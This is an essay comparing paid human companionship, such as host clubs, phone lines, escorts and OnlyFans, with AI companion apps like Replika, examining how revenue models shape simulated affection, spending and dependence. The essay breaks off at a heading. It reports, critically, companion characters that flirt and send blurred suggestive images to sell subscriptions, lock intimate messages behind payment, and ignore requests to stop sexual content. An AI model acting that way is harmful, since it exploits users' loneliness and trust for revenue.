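# Paid companionship and AI companions: how revenue shapes simulated affection, spending and dependence

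## What is sold in paid companionship and in companion apps

In paid companionship, the customer pays mainly for a person's attention, conversation or affection, with or without sex. Examples include the dance halls of 1920s Chicago, Tokyo's hostess bars and host clubs, telephone chat lines and much of the paid messaging on today's subscription sites. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or sells as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. Both businesses sell the sense of mattering to someone, and the seller usually earns more when the customer comes back or buys extras. Ethnographers, economists and courts have documented for about a century how such earnings affect what staff in the human trades say to customers, while the record on companion apps covers only a few years.

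### An evening at a host club and a boyfriend on an app

*Staged Seduction* describes how a man approached its author, the anthropologist Akiko Takeyama, in Tokyo's red-light district, Kabuki-chō, in September 2004. He offered her a first visit to his host club, a bar where women pay for the company of men, for 5,000 yen, then about $50. At the club the host, who went by Shin, sat close to her while junior hosts poured drinks and told her that women named Akiko tend to be beautiful. They also asked where she lived, how much she liked drinking and what her hobbies were. She came to realise that her answers let them judge how much money she had and how likely she was to return. After closing time Shin took her to a bar, confided that he had lost important clients and was struggling to keep a recent promotion, and insisted on paying the 4,000-yen bill. The next day he texted to ask about her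 research. She suggested an interview in a coffee shop, but he wanted her to return to the club, where another visit would cost at least 20,000 yen. His texts grew shorter and stopped after she told him that a different club had agreed to host her research. Takeyama could not decide whether he had wanted a friend or was trying to win a customer, and the customers she later interviewed had struggled with much the same question.

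The Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend* describes its writer's experience with Replika, one of the largest and longest-running companion apps, which she joined in early 2026. A five-minute quiz asked what she wanted to experience with an AI boyfriend and whether she worried about being judged for it. The app then showed her the prices, before any conversation. She bought a plan for €78.99 a year that included ten "video selfies" a week and a weekly hour of access to the character's "inner thoughts", and she named the character Matt. She earned a reward for opening the app each day, and one of these was a hoodie for Matt. The app also included a diary, written in Matt's voice, about their growing relationship. Most of the conversation bored her, and about half of Matt's messages ended in a question about her thoughts or feelings. At her friends' urging, she typed that she hated Matt and was only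 doing this out of obligation, and a caption under the reply described hurt and confusion. She felt guilty, even though she knew there was nobody to hurt.

Other people got more out of the same product. In *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me*, the relationship researchers Marigold and Logel (2026) describe being charmed by a Replika that answered at once, greeted news of an ice-cream outing with "Oh hell yes!" and never changed the subject. In *I Had an AI Boyfriend for One Month*, viceint often forgot about the app at first but in the last days sometimes spent three hours a day on it, partly for the sake of the experiment. All of these people signed up to write about the product, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of ordinary customers, but their accounts are more reliable on what was for sale. On top of a subscription of about €20 a month, viceint could use tokens to buy clothes,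 furniture, hobbies and personality traits for the character. Tokens were earned by opening the app daily or bought with a credit card.

Shin had sales to keep up and could lose interest, which he did. With Replika, no employee had to sit through Matt's conversations. The company encouraged the customer to return through features its staff had built beforehand, such as the quiz, the daily reward and the diary.

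### The human trades

Taxi-dance halls spread through American cities in the 1920s. Men bought tickets, typically for ten cents each, and exchanged each one for a dance with a woman who worked for the hall and kept about half the price. The classic study is Paul Cressey's *The Taxi-Dance Hall* (1932), which covers Chicago.

In Japanese hostess bars, women pour drinks for men, light their cigarettes and flatter them, and for decades the customers' employers often paid the bill. In host clubs, men entertain women, who spend from $200 a night to $10,000 or more, Takeyama said in *Book examines commodification of feelings, love in Tokyo's host clubs* (2016). Hosts call acting in love with a customer to keep her spending *gijiren'ai*, or pseudo-romance.

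Telephone chat lines charged callers by the minute, and some employed people to keep callers company, whether they talked about sex or about the caller's day. Strip clubs take money at the door and the bar, while dancers often earn most of theirs from private dances and from sitting with regulars. Escorts charge by the hour or the night, and many advertise a "girlfriend experience" that includes a good deal of conversation. A column in The Japan Times argued that customers of sex workers are often paying for a feeling of intimacy rather than for sex.

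OnlyFans, a subscription site that started in London in 2016, lets performers charge followers a monthly fee and extra for individual messages, photographs and videos. Hired workers called chatters sometimes write to paying customers in the performer's name. On livestreaming platforms, viewers buy virtual gifts and send them to the broadcaster. The platform keeps a share, and the broadcaster often thanks the giver by name in front of the other viewers.

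### How many apps, and how many people

Definitions of AI companions differ. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) restricts the term to chatbots that users customise into partner-like avatars and that companies market for friendship, emotional support or romance. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) includes any application that prompts people to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way, and counts part of the use of ChatGPT. Under the narrower definition, ChatGPT is not an AI companion, even for someone who confides in it every night. Most of the large figures cited for AI companions rely on the broader definition.

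The number of companion apps is fairly well established. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, a count taken from TechCrunch. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* gives a newer figure of almost 500. Revenue is still small. TechCrunch reported that the apps were on track to earn $120 million in 2025. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) repeats a forecast of $31.1 billion by 2032. If that forecast covers the same products, the market would have to grow about 260-fold to reach it.

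Audience figures are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions services with tens of millions of active users, but the companies reported those figures themselves. Replika claims forty million users, according to The Yale Review. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation* gives the app 30.7 million downloads and about 542,000 monthly active users, fewer than one for every fifty downloads. Qian and colleagues estimated that 110 platforms received between 1.1 and 2.2 billion monthly visits in early 2025. The range is wide because they had to guess what share of general chatbot use is companionship, and the studies they relied on supported shares from 3.4% to 39.8%.

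Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The best-known figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which found that 72% of American teenagers had done so as of spring 2025. As Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained, the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included tools like ChatGPT. That autumn, Pew Research Center instead asked teenagers what they used chatbots for. Its *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly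 a third of all the children surveyed. The questions and ages differ too much to treat the difference between 12% and a third as a trend.

The broadest recent figure for adults comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, which found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults online had social or emotional interactions with AI, again counting ChatGPT and its rivals. Of that group, 31% (about 8% of adults online) considered the chatbot a friend, and 9% (about 2.4% of adults online) had ever used AI for sexual chat or roleplay.

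The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* found much higher rates among young adults. Among Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulates a committed partner, and 13% said they often roleplayed romantically or sexually with one. People of that age make up about a fifth of American adults, so the two surveys are consistent only if hardly anyone older does it. Even then, the 13% counts only people who roleplayed "often", while the other survey counted anyone who had "ever" done so. *Simulated Soulmates* also used wider wording, romantic *or* sexual, which may explain some of the gap. A Gallup survey that the institute cites found that 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly.

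### What the companies measure

Subscription businesses watch churn, the share of paying customers who leave in a given period, usually a month. From churn they work out lifetime value, the total profit they expect from one customer before that customer leaves. With steady churn the sum is simple:

lifetime value = monthly profit per customer ÷ monthly churn

Suppose a subscriber brings in €5 of profit a month and 10% of subscribers leave each month. The average subscriber stays ten months and brings in €50. If the company cuts the share who leave each month to 5%, the average rises to €100 without any change in price. Individual customers can differ widely from the average, though, because in many of these trades a small group of heavy spenders supplies a large share of revenue.

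Engagement optimisation means changing a product, by testing or by training, so that people use it longer or return more often. A company might give half its users a daily reward, give the other half none, and keep whichever version brings more people back. Outsiders rarely see such tests, but they can see the rewards. Rauh and colleagues examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. Three of them (Replika, Linky and Paradot) gave users in-app currency for the first visit of each day, and all five nudged users in some way to return regularly.

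The same team logged 276 instances of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into benefiting the company at the expense of their own welfare. A typical one was a large "subscribe" button with a tiny X for declining. The annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as salesmanship, as when a character thanked the user after a purchase.

Dependence means use that a person finds hard to reduce and that continues despite harm to their finances, health or relationships. Someone can talk to an app for an hour every evening, or run up a large bill at a host club, without being dependent.

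### Feeling as work, and feeling within limits

The basic term in the study of these trades, emotional labour, comes from Arlie Hochschild's *The Managed Heart* (1983). It means producing or managing feelings as part of a paid job. Her main case was flight attendants, whose trainers taught them to think of the cabin as their own living room and of a rude passenger as someone frightened or in trouble. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, where the worker changes only her face and voice, from deep acting, where she works up the feeling itself. Shin's job required one or the other all night. The term only partly fits companion apps, because nobody has shown that a chatbot manages any feeling when it displays one, though the customer's side of the exchange can look much the same.

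Elizabeth Bernstein, in *Temporarily Yours* (2007), studied sex workers and their clients in San Francisco and European cities. She found that many clients wanted what she called bounded authenticity, an emotional connection that seems real but has agreed limits of time and obligation, rather than a quick mechanical service or a love affair. An escort who sells the girlfriend experience may talk over dinner, kiss and listen with warmth that feels real and sometimes is, but neither person owes the other a phone call after the booking ends. Clients valued this limit as well as the warmth. By that standard, Shin's text the next day crossed the boundary, and a companion app that is open at all hours has very little boundary.

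American sociologists who wrote about strip clubs in the 1970s and 1980s used a harsher phrase, "counterfeit intimacy". For example, a dancer asks a customer about his job and tells him he isn't like the others while she works out whether he will buy another dance. Customers are often not fooled, although the phrase implies that they are. Takeyama said in *Book examines commodification of feelings, love in Tokyo's host clubs* that host-club customers know the romance is not real but still value it, because even feigned attraction reassures them that they are attractive. Academic writing on AI companions uses similar labels, "artificial intimacy" and "pseudo-intimacy". *Companion AI and Ethical Design* points out that these labels make assumptions about what such an interaction can be before anyone has studied it.

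### Does payment spoil intimacy?

Critics of commodification argue that payment changes what the buyer of companionship gets. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel argues that a hired friend may do everything a friend does but is not a friend, because the payment dissolves the friendship the customer wanted to buy. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that intimate goods depend on each person giving freely and for the other's sake, so a buyer can get the acts and the words but not the regard that gave them their worth. The researchers James Muldoon and Jul Jeonghyun Parke have since accused companion apps of commodifying intimacy.

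In *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005), Viviana Zelizer argues that people mix money and affection all the time. Parents pay nannies whom they want to love their children, and suitors buy rings. She rejects what she calls the "hostile worlds" view, the belief that money and affection belong to separate spheres and contaminate each other on contact. People work hard to match the payment to the relationship, she argues, so that a gift does not look like a wage or a wage like a bribe. She asks whether the terms of a given mixture suit the relationship and treat both sides fairly.

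Courts have had to do this matching. In *United States v. Harris* (1991), an American appeals court heard the case of twin sisters who had each received more than half a million dollars from a wealthy widower. They owed income tax on the money if it was pay, but not if it was a gift. The court threw out the tax convictions, reasoning that a person may treat money from a lover as a gift so long as the relationship amounts to more than specific payments for specific sessions of sex.

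Sandel is surely right that nobody can buy sincere regard as such, and that a seller who claims to supply it is misdescribing the goods. But that tells us little about how a ten-cent dance differs from a $10,000 night, which Zelizer's question helps explain. Her account is weaker for apps. Nannies and parents, or lovers, work out their terms between them, however unequally. A Replika subscriber deals with a character that has no terms of its own, while the company sets the price and can change the character. The subscriber may never think of the company as a party to the relationship.

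### What the comparison can and cannot establish

Dance halls, host clubs and phone lines differ in almost everything except how they make money. If several of them also treat customers in the same way, how they make money is a plausible cause, and it is reasonable to look for the same treatment in an app that makes money as they do. The app may not treat customers like this, though, because law, competition or the company's own scruples can stop it from acting on the incentive.

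This evidence cannot show how often a given app does harm. Ethnographers choose which clubs to study, and courts mostly hear cases that went wrong. When Rauh and colleagues examined the apps directly, they followed a script on new accounts, sent only a few messages and saw what a new user sees. They say their work shows what the software can produce but does not systematically test the underlying models. To find out how many of Replika's roughly half a million monthly users are worse off for using it, researchers would need the company's logs, or would have to follow many users for months and compare them with similar people who never signed up.

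## How the unit of payment shapes the seller's interest

A customer can pay for companionship by the dance, the minute, the drink, the message or the month, and on some services an advertiser pays instead. The customer may want much the same thing in each case, somebody's attention for an evening, but what benefits the seller differs a great deal. A seller paid by the dance earns more from another song, one paid by the minute from a longer call, and one paid by the drink from a second bottle.

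### Dances, minutes and drinks

The dance halls Cressey studied sold companionship in very small units. Each ten-cent ticket bought one dance, which often lasted little more than a minute. The dancers were called taxi-dancers because, like cabs, they were open to anyone who paid and earned in proportion to the ride. A bored man could stop after one ticket, which gave him more protection than most later customers of these trades have had. The hall gained from short songs, while the dancer gained from regulars who bought tickets by the strip. Cressey described dancers who let such men believe that a romance had begun.

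A telephone chat line charges for as long as the line is open, so pauses, digressions and long goodbyes all earn money. An operator who settles a caller's worry in five minutes brings in a quarter of what she would have in twenty. Some companies paid operators by the minute of talk and others paid an hourly wage. An operator on an hourly wage gains nothing from a longer call, so the company has to give her another reason to prolong it, such as a target for average call length.

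A host in a host club typically earns a commission of around half of what his customers spend, mostly on alcohol. He earns little from a customer who talks about her week for an hour over one drink, while a single bottle of champagne can bring him more than many such hours. The drink is a worse unit for the customer than the dance ticket because the price of a bottle has no upper limit and each one leaves her less able to judge whether to buy the next. Some jurisdictions ban commissions on drinks.

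### The part of the job that nobody pays for

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can usually measure only some of them. One of their examples is a schoolteacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores. She will concentrate on the basic skills that are tested and give less time to curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

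The reasoning is short. Suppose a host divides his effort between selling bottles, *x*, and looking after the customer, *y*, which includes noticing when she has drunk enough or can't afford the evening. The club pays him

pay = s + wx

where *s* is a fixed wage and *w* is what he earns for each unit of effort spent selling. If both kinds of effort tire him equally, the cost to him depends only on the total, *x* + *y*. Moving an hour from *y* to *x* then costs him nothing and earns him *w*. He will keep moving hours until none are left for *y*, however small *w* is. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who cares about both tasks may do best to lower *w*, sometimes to zero. They assume that people do a fair amount of work without a bonus, and a host on a fixed wage has no financial reason to prefer one task to the other.

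The result weakens when one task helps the other. A host who stops a regular from ruining herself may keep her as a customer for years, so looking after her helps him sell. He may also simply like her. But the model assumes an employer who wants both tasks done, and the owner of a host club may not care about *y* at all. Only the customer is sure to want it, and the club gives her no way to pay for it.

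Companies that run companion apps face the same choice about what to reward. A host on commission can still take pity on a customer at two in the morning and put her in a taxi, but an app will suggest going to bed only if someone at the company designs or trains it to, and that person's managers will usually be tracking usage and revenue.

### OnlyFans and the move to single purchases

OnlyFans sells both monthly subscriptions and individual purchases. The company takes 20% of every payment and the performer keeps 80%. According to Bloomberg's *OnlyFans Owner Paid $701 Million as Dividend Hits Record* (2025), the fee applies to subscriptions, videos, pictures and chats alike. The company therefore earns the same from a fan's dollar however the fan spends it, and the performers decide which purchases to push. The performers' share is high for the trade. According to *OnlyFans*, a profile by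 the investment research firm Sacra, live sex-show sites such as MyFreeCams keep 40%.

Many OnlyFans performers price the subscription low. *Cashing in on Contacts* (Vallina, Castro and Tyson, 2023) reports an average fee of $9.99 a month across 438,665 performers' public profiles, with 17% charging nothing. A free subscription works much like a host club's cheap first visit, since the performer can then sell messages, photographs and videos one at a time. About 16% of the performers also linked to an Amazon wishlist, where fans could buy them presents without OnlyFans getting a share. The average list held 54 products, most of them priced between $10 and $50, which is more than a typical month's subscription.

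*Breaking Down OnlyFans' Stunning Economics*, by the media analyst Matthew Ball, describes how top performers combine the two units. They may offer a free tier, paid tiers at $5 and $10 a month, and a VIP tier at $100. They may also sell some extras only to people in the top tier. To keep subscribers from cancelling, many reserve older material for long-standing ones. The top tier often includes direct messages, where fans can make requests that lead to further charges.

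Most of the platform's recent growth has come from single purchases. Ball calculated that between the financial years 2021 and 2023, spending on subscriptions rose by 9%, while spending on single purchases rose by 70% and accounted for 88% of the total increase. His figures imply that single purchases grew from a little under half of all spending to about 60%. Ball puts total spending in 2023 at $6.3 billion, and Fortune (2024) puts it at $6.6 billion. The higher figure is probably right, because Ball also says that performers received $5.3 billion, which is 80% of $6.6 billion.

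Ball (2025), in *Briefing*, reported total spending of $7.2 billion for 2024 and a sharper contrast between subscriptions, which had fallen by 12% since 2021, and single purchases, which had risen by 95%. Those percentages can't describe the whole platform. Combined with the dollar amounts he gives, they imply spending of about $3.3 billion in 2021, while his earlier figures imply $4.8 billion. They do fit the United States, because they imply about $4.6 billion for 2024, and Ball gives American spending that year as $4.64 billion. If he measured only American spending, fans there spent about two dollars on single purchases for every dollar on subscriptions in 2024.

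The figures are consistent with sellers moving towards whichever unit of payment doesn't cap what a customer can spend, but there are more ordinary explanations. A performer who cuts her subscription fee from $10 to nothing and sells the same photographs by message has moved income from subscriptions to messages without anyone spending more. The accounts also don't separate conversation from pornography. Screenshots posted by the rapper Bhad Bhabie showed that more than half of her OnlyFans revenue came from paid messages to individual fans, but nobody has verified them, and the messages may have included custom pictures and video.

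Most fans spend modest amounts, but a small group spends heavily. Eastern Eye's *OnlyFans made £513m in dividends for its owner before he died* (2026) reports 132 million paying subscribers in 2025, and Sacra estimates that fans spent about $7.8 billion that year. That averages roughly $59 each, or about six months of one subscription at the average price Vallina and colleagues found.

### What a subscriber is worth

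A flat subscription breaks the link between the hour and the money. Lifetime value, which is monthly profit divided by monthly churn, shows what takes its place once monthly profit is split into its parts:

V = (p + (r − c)h) / q

Here *p* is the monthly fee and *h* is the number of hours a customer uses the app each month. For each of those hours, the company earns *r* from credits or advertising and spends *c* on computing. Monthly churn is *q*.

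In an invented example, a subscriber pays a flat $15 and talks to the app for 30 hours each month, and each hour costs the company five cents in computing. If 10% of subscribers leave each month, she is worth (15 − 0.05 × 30) / 0.10, or $135, to the company. If she doubles her hours and is no less likely to leave, her value falls to $120, because the company pays for more computing without earning more each month. Doubling her hours makes her more valuable only if it lowers her monthly chance of leaving below about 8.9%.

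Now suppose the app also earns 20 cents an hour from credits or advertising. She is then worth $195 at 30 hours and $240 at 60, even if churn stays the same.

| Hours a month | Monthly churn | Value with a flat fee only | Value with a fee plus $0.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $150 | $150 |
| 30 | 10% | $135 | $195 |
| 60 | 10% | $120 | $240 |
| 30 | 5% | $270 | $390 |

When customers pay a flat fee, halving the rate at which they cancel doubles each customer's value to the company, while doubling the hours they use the service lowers it by 11%. The company therefore gains from attachment, meaning anything that makes customers unwilling to leave, but has no direct interest in long sessions. A company that sells credits or advertising gains from both attachment and long sessions.

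However, the flat fee only weakly protects against long sessions. In the example, an extra hour a month costs the company five cents and pays for itself if it lowers monthly churn by 0.037 percentage points. A company that believes talking more makes people stay longer will therefore encourage them to talk more. It would need good evidence to be sure that talking more has this effect, since people who already like the app will both talk more and stay longer.

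The flat fee in the first row of the table creates a different temptation. For a given rate of churn, the most profitable customer is one who pays and never opens the app. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), found that gym members on monthly contracts of more than $70 went so rarely that they paid over $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. A companion app can also earn money from forgotten subscriptions, and in those cases the company does best by leaving the customer alone.

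### How companion apps charge

Most companion apps are free to start and charge for extras such as romantic or sexual content, a richer personality or better conversation. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) reports that subscriptions bring in most of the revenue. A user who never pays costs the company money, which in the invented example would be $1.50 a month for 30 hours of conversation. The company can recover that only by getting some free users to pay or by finding another source of income.

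Companion apps can push users to pay very early. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts a test of Replika by the legal scholar Claire Boine. She had set the character to be a friend, but three minutes after she downloaded the app, and after sixteen messages, it wrote that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. The app then showed her a blurred, suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly. Muldoon and Parke describe a similar sales tactic in which a voice message was locked until the user paid. The text beside it read "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time".

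Some apps sell credits or single items on top of the subscription, which removes the limit on what a user can spend each month. Figueroa mentions a married man whose wife found out that he had spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. A flat subscription of $15 a month would take more than fifty-five years to cost that much. This is one extreme case, and it doesn't show how common such bills are.

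Advertising is still a minor source of income. Muldoon and Parke cite a 2024 estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that companion apps earned about three cents per hour of use through subscriptions, and might earn five times as much with the kind of advertising that social media companies sell. The subscriber in the example above pays 50 cents an hour, so the three-cent average presumably includes many people who pay nothing. With computing at five cents an hour, a rise from three cents to fifteen would turn each extra hour of talk from a loss into a gain.

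Character.AI, a companion service, raised $150 million in 2023, when it had no revenue. According to Muldoon and Parke, its pitch to investors left open the possibility of earning money from brand partnerships and from promotional content placed in conversations.

### The case against advertising in the conversation

Figueroa argues that the law should keep advertising out of a companion's dialogue because what people expect depends on the setting. A shopper expects a sales assistant to recommend things and discounts the advice. Someone telling a companion app about a bad day is looking for comfort and isn't on guard. If the reply suggests a mindfulness app in the same sympathetic tone, the user may not recognise it as a sales message. In Figueroa's other examples, a companion recommends a beauty product to a user who mentions feeling unattractive, and a simulation of a dead relative steers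 a mourner towards goods that recall that person.

Users of a companion app state their moods in plain words, while advertisers on other sites have to guess them from clicks. Figueroa adds that each purchase would probably be small, so few customers would notice a loss or think it worth suing over, although the total across millions of conversations could be large. European consumer law offers a starting point, since it treats concealed commercial intent as misleading when it is likely to change what a customer decides to buy, even if every statement about the product is true.

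This is mostly a warning about the future. Figueroa says that companion apps have not yet fully adopted such advertising and that it is unclear whether they will. Advertising has come to general-purpose chatbots first, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in 2026.

The case against disguised advertising is strong, but a clearly labelled advertisement beside the conversation is harder to object to, because the user knows what it is. Figueroa answers that selling changes the character of the whole exchange, including the parts without advertisements. That may be true, but it is a claim about how users react, and Figueroa supports it with legal and philosophical argument rather than experiments.

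A ban on outside advertising would also miss companies' promotion of their own products. Boine's blurred selfie promoted Replika's own subscription, and a host who asks for champagne is likewise selling the house's product during an intimate conversation. A rule that fully followed Figueroa's reasoning would have to cover these sales too. Companies would then have to move their offers out of the character's messages and onto a separate screen, as Replika did with the price list that its customer in The Yale Review saw before she began talking to Matt.

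### Does the business model exploit loneliness?

Muldoon and Parke's criticism is broader than Figueroa's and also applies to plain subscriptions. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. Customers want to feel better and remain independent, but the more they depend on the app, the more revenue and data they provide. They regard this paradox as structural, a result of companies' financial incentives and human psychology, but acknowledge that it does not harm every user.

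A subscription, however, has to be renewed. Customers can cancel if the app bores or upsets them, so a company that wants to keep them for years has to give them something they value. A flat fee also limits what it can charge them in any month. Muldoon and Parke partly agree. They write that a service people value can align commercial and user interests "to some extent", and they cite research suggesting that companions may relieve loneliness at low cost. If an app does relieve a customer's loneliness, renewing may be a good decision.

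The two sides disagree about what a company can learn from a renewal. The formula for a customer's lifetime value doesn't include her wellbeing, which affects the result only if it changes how likely she is to cancel. The company receives the same $15 whether she stays because the app does her good, because she has come to depend on it, or because she has forgotten the charge on her card. It also records the same lost subscriber whether she cancels because the character was dull or because she has made friends and no longer needs it, though the second outcome is a success by the standard of the company's own advertising.

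Subscriptions therefore align the company's interest with that of customers who are better off staying. The company's interest still conflicts with that of customers who would be better off leaving, even if it lowers the price or removes the advertisements. The reply is also weaker for long plans that renew automatically. A customer on Replika's yearly plan decides whether to renew only once a year, and only if she remembers to.

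This kind of incentive is common, though, and isn't exploitation by itself. A physiotherapist who charges by the session loses income when a patient recovers. Most physiotherapists still try to cure people, because of their training, professional rules and the hope that grateful patients will recommend them. A companion app company might also gain customers through recommendations from users who left happy, which the formula doesn't include. But the company has no professional body to answer to, and people may be less willing to recommend an AI companion than a physiotherapist.

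As evidence of how companies behave, Muldoon and Parke reproduce Replika advertisements and say that the app's maker, Luka, has aimed its marketing at lonely men and at people who suffered childhood trauma. They also cite a study of Google Play reviews in which roughly 800 users complained that Replika characters had introduced unwanted sexual content and ignored requests to stop. Reviews can't show how common this was, since people with a grievance are more likely to write one. Together with the locked voice messages, this evidence makes a fair case that at least one large company has used loneliness and sexual curiosity to win customers and sell them upgrades.

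It is weaker evidence for the paradox itself, which concerns what happens to customers after they have paid. Stronger evidence would be a company choosing retention over its customers' recovery, for example by testing a feature that encouraged users to call a friend and dropping it because more of them cancelled. Muldoon and Parke present no internal test of this kind from Luka or any other company.

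## How affection is performed and made believable

A seller who profits when customers return needs them to believe that the attention is at least partly sincere. Ethnographers who worked in these trades, or interviewed people who did, found that workers in very different businesses use much the same methods. They remember details about customers, confide in them, match their moods, give them a little time without charge and keep the money out of sight.

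### A second "real" name

In *G-Strings and Sympathy* (2002), the anthropologist Katherine Frank asked what regular customers of strip clubs were buying when club rules forbade them to touch anyone. She spent six years dancing in clubs in a southeastern American city she calls Laurelton. Over 14 months, she interviewed 30 regulars, some her own customers and some other dancers'. Men often paid dancers just to sit and talk.

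Every dancer had a stage name. According to Steinberg's (2005) review of the book, dancers also had a second invented name, which they confided to customers as if it were their real one. Salon's *G-strings and Ph.D.s* (2003), an interview with Frank, also mentions fake home numbers, which rang mobile phones that dancers kept for regulars who thought of themselves as friends. A customer who knows that the stage name is false will look for the woman behind it, and the second name lets him think he has found her. The confession by Takeyama's host about losing clients may have worked similarly, because an admission of weakness doesn't sound like a sales pitch.

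Remembering details about a customer takes less invention. Dancers got to know their regulars' quirks and troubles over the years, and Frank found that real affection sometimes followed, though generally less than the dancers displayed. Dancers also looked forward to seeing regulars, if only for the money or as a break from duller company. So a man who thought his dancer liked him could be right, but he had no good way to tell how much she did, and she had little reason to correct him if he overestimated it.

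### Sounding like what the customer expects

Workers on telephone lines have only their voices to work with. The linguist Kira Hall (1995) began the research for *Lip Service on the Fantasy Lines* in San Francisco in 1991. She interviewed eleven women and one man in the phone-sex business, including nine call-takers, two managers and a company co-owner. She found them with the help of a sex-information hotline. Most had been to college and supported the industry, so her sample probably leaves out the people who hated the work.

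One operator, Andy, played a woman called Emily for male callers. He said callers wanted Emily to share their mood and enjoy the call too. He kept his voice soft, because on the telephone "you *are* in somebody's ear". Samantha, a manager, kept stopping to ask whether the caller liked what he was hearing, and coaxed silent callers into talking. In its training manual, a New York company told operators to ask callers what they did for fun and, if the talk stayed clean, to tell a story from a film or book as if it had really happened. Another operator, Rachel, could describe her looks for five minutes. She said this wasn't just wasting time, since callers needed a picture in their minds. The line charged by the minute, so the description also brought in five minutes' revenue.

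It hardly mattered whether operators were who they claimed to be. Some callers who asked for a Black woman refused to believe operators who were Black, because they didn't sound like the stereotype, but believed a colleague who put on a crude version of it. One manager told Hall that the best "white woman" her company ever had was Black. These callers were comparing the voice with one they had already imagined, and people probably judge warmth in much the same way. *The Ordinary Nature of Fantasy*, another study of phone-sex work, argues that a call succeeds more through the operator's skill at making it feel real than through the fantasy itself.

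The anthropologist Anne Allison described a different use of flattery in *Nightwork* (1994), for which she worked as a hostess in a Tokyo club for four months in 1981. Most of the customers were businessmen entertaining colleagues or clients. A hostess laughed at a man's jokes, praised his singing and put up with teasing about her body, which made him look good in front of the others at the table. Her attention was useful to him even if he knew she would praise the next table's singing too. A man visiting a strip club alone seems to care much more about believing that a dancer has singled him out.

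### Free time and hidden money

Allison's customers rarely had to think about the price, because their employers paid the bill. Escorts have to hide the payment themselves. Many ask the client to leave the fee in an envelope at the start, so that neither has to mention it again. Salon's *Paying for sex — and love* (2012), an interview with the sex researcher Christine Milrod, describes clients who want the illusion that no cash changes hands.

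Unpaid time makes affection more believable because the host gives something up, but it can also be a sound investment. Suppose a host spends a free hour with a customer when he could have earned $50. If she comes back, she will spend $1,000, and he will keep half. The hour pays for itself if it raises the chance of her return by more than ten percentage points (50 ÷ 500). He might stay because he likes her or only because he expects to profit, and she can't tell which from the free hour alone.

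### What customers pay for seeming sincerity

Surveys of escorts' clients show strong demand for this kind of performance. *The Hobbyist and the Girlfriend Experience* (Milrod and Monto, 2012) surveyed 584 men who used The Erotic Review, a website where customers rate sex workers. The men preferred the "girlfriend experience" to every other personal quality or behaviour on the questionnaire. Salon reports that 78.5% wanted the woman to be romantic and tender. Most respondents were white, middle-aged and highly educated, with six-figure incomes, so they don't represent everyone who pays for sex. But *This is me, this is what I am, I am a man*, based on interviews with 35 British clients in 2007 and 2008, also found men who wanted intimacy, female friendship and conversation in a setting they could control.

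Milrod and the sociologist Ronald Weitzer analysed 2,442 postings on an online forum for escorts' clients. George Washington University's *GW Researcher Finds One-Third of Escort Service Clients Want a Relationship* (2012) reports that an estimated one-third of clients want a relationship, but the researchers reviewed postings rather than surveying people. If they counted each posting separately, a man who wrote ten posts about the same woman would count ten times. Forum writers are also unusual customers. Milrod and Monto report that fewer than 10% of the people who logged in to The Erotic Review wrote reviews, and only about 1% of those reviewers posted on the discussion boards, which is fewer than one in a thousand of those who logged in. The study shows that some clients want a relationship and talk about it at length, but the share of all clients who want one could be much lower than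 a third.

Prices are better evidence of what clients value than what people say, because clients have to pay them. In *Client Desires and the Price of Seduction*, Nelson, Korgan and colleagues compared the advertised rates of 839 independent American escorts with what the women wrote on their websites. They concluded that clients most value services that are seductive and resemble unpaid relationships. But these are asking prices, which may differ from what clients paid. An escort with rich clients may also charge more and write warmer advertisements without the warmth raising her rate.

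*The Prostitute's Allure* indirectly estimates how strongly personality is linked to sex workers' earnings. Better-looking sex workers earn more, a difference economists call a beauty premium. The premium shrank by as much as half once the researchers accounted for how well the women communicated and how appealing their personalities were, so part of the apparent payment for beauty was linked to being good company. The study measured a pleasant manner, which isn't quite the same as apparent affection.

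Online reviews have probably strengthened the incentive to perform. A person interviewed for Cunningham and Kendall's *Prostitution, technology, and the law* (2010) remembered when sex workers commonly said they never kissed clients, but kissing had since become much more common. Cunningham and Kendall note that workers put substantial effort into keeping their reviews high. Milrod and Monto cite earlier research in which women who appeared to enjoy themselves got better reviews. Reviewers can rate only how the encounter seemed to them, so a woman who feigns pleasure well can score as high as one who feels it.

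### What customers believe

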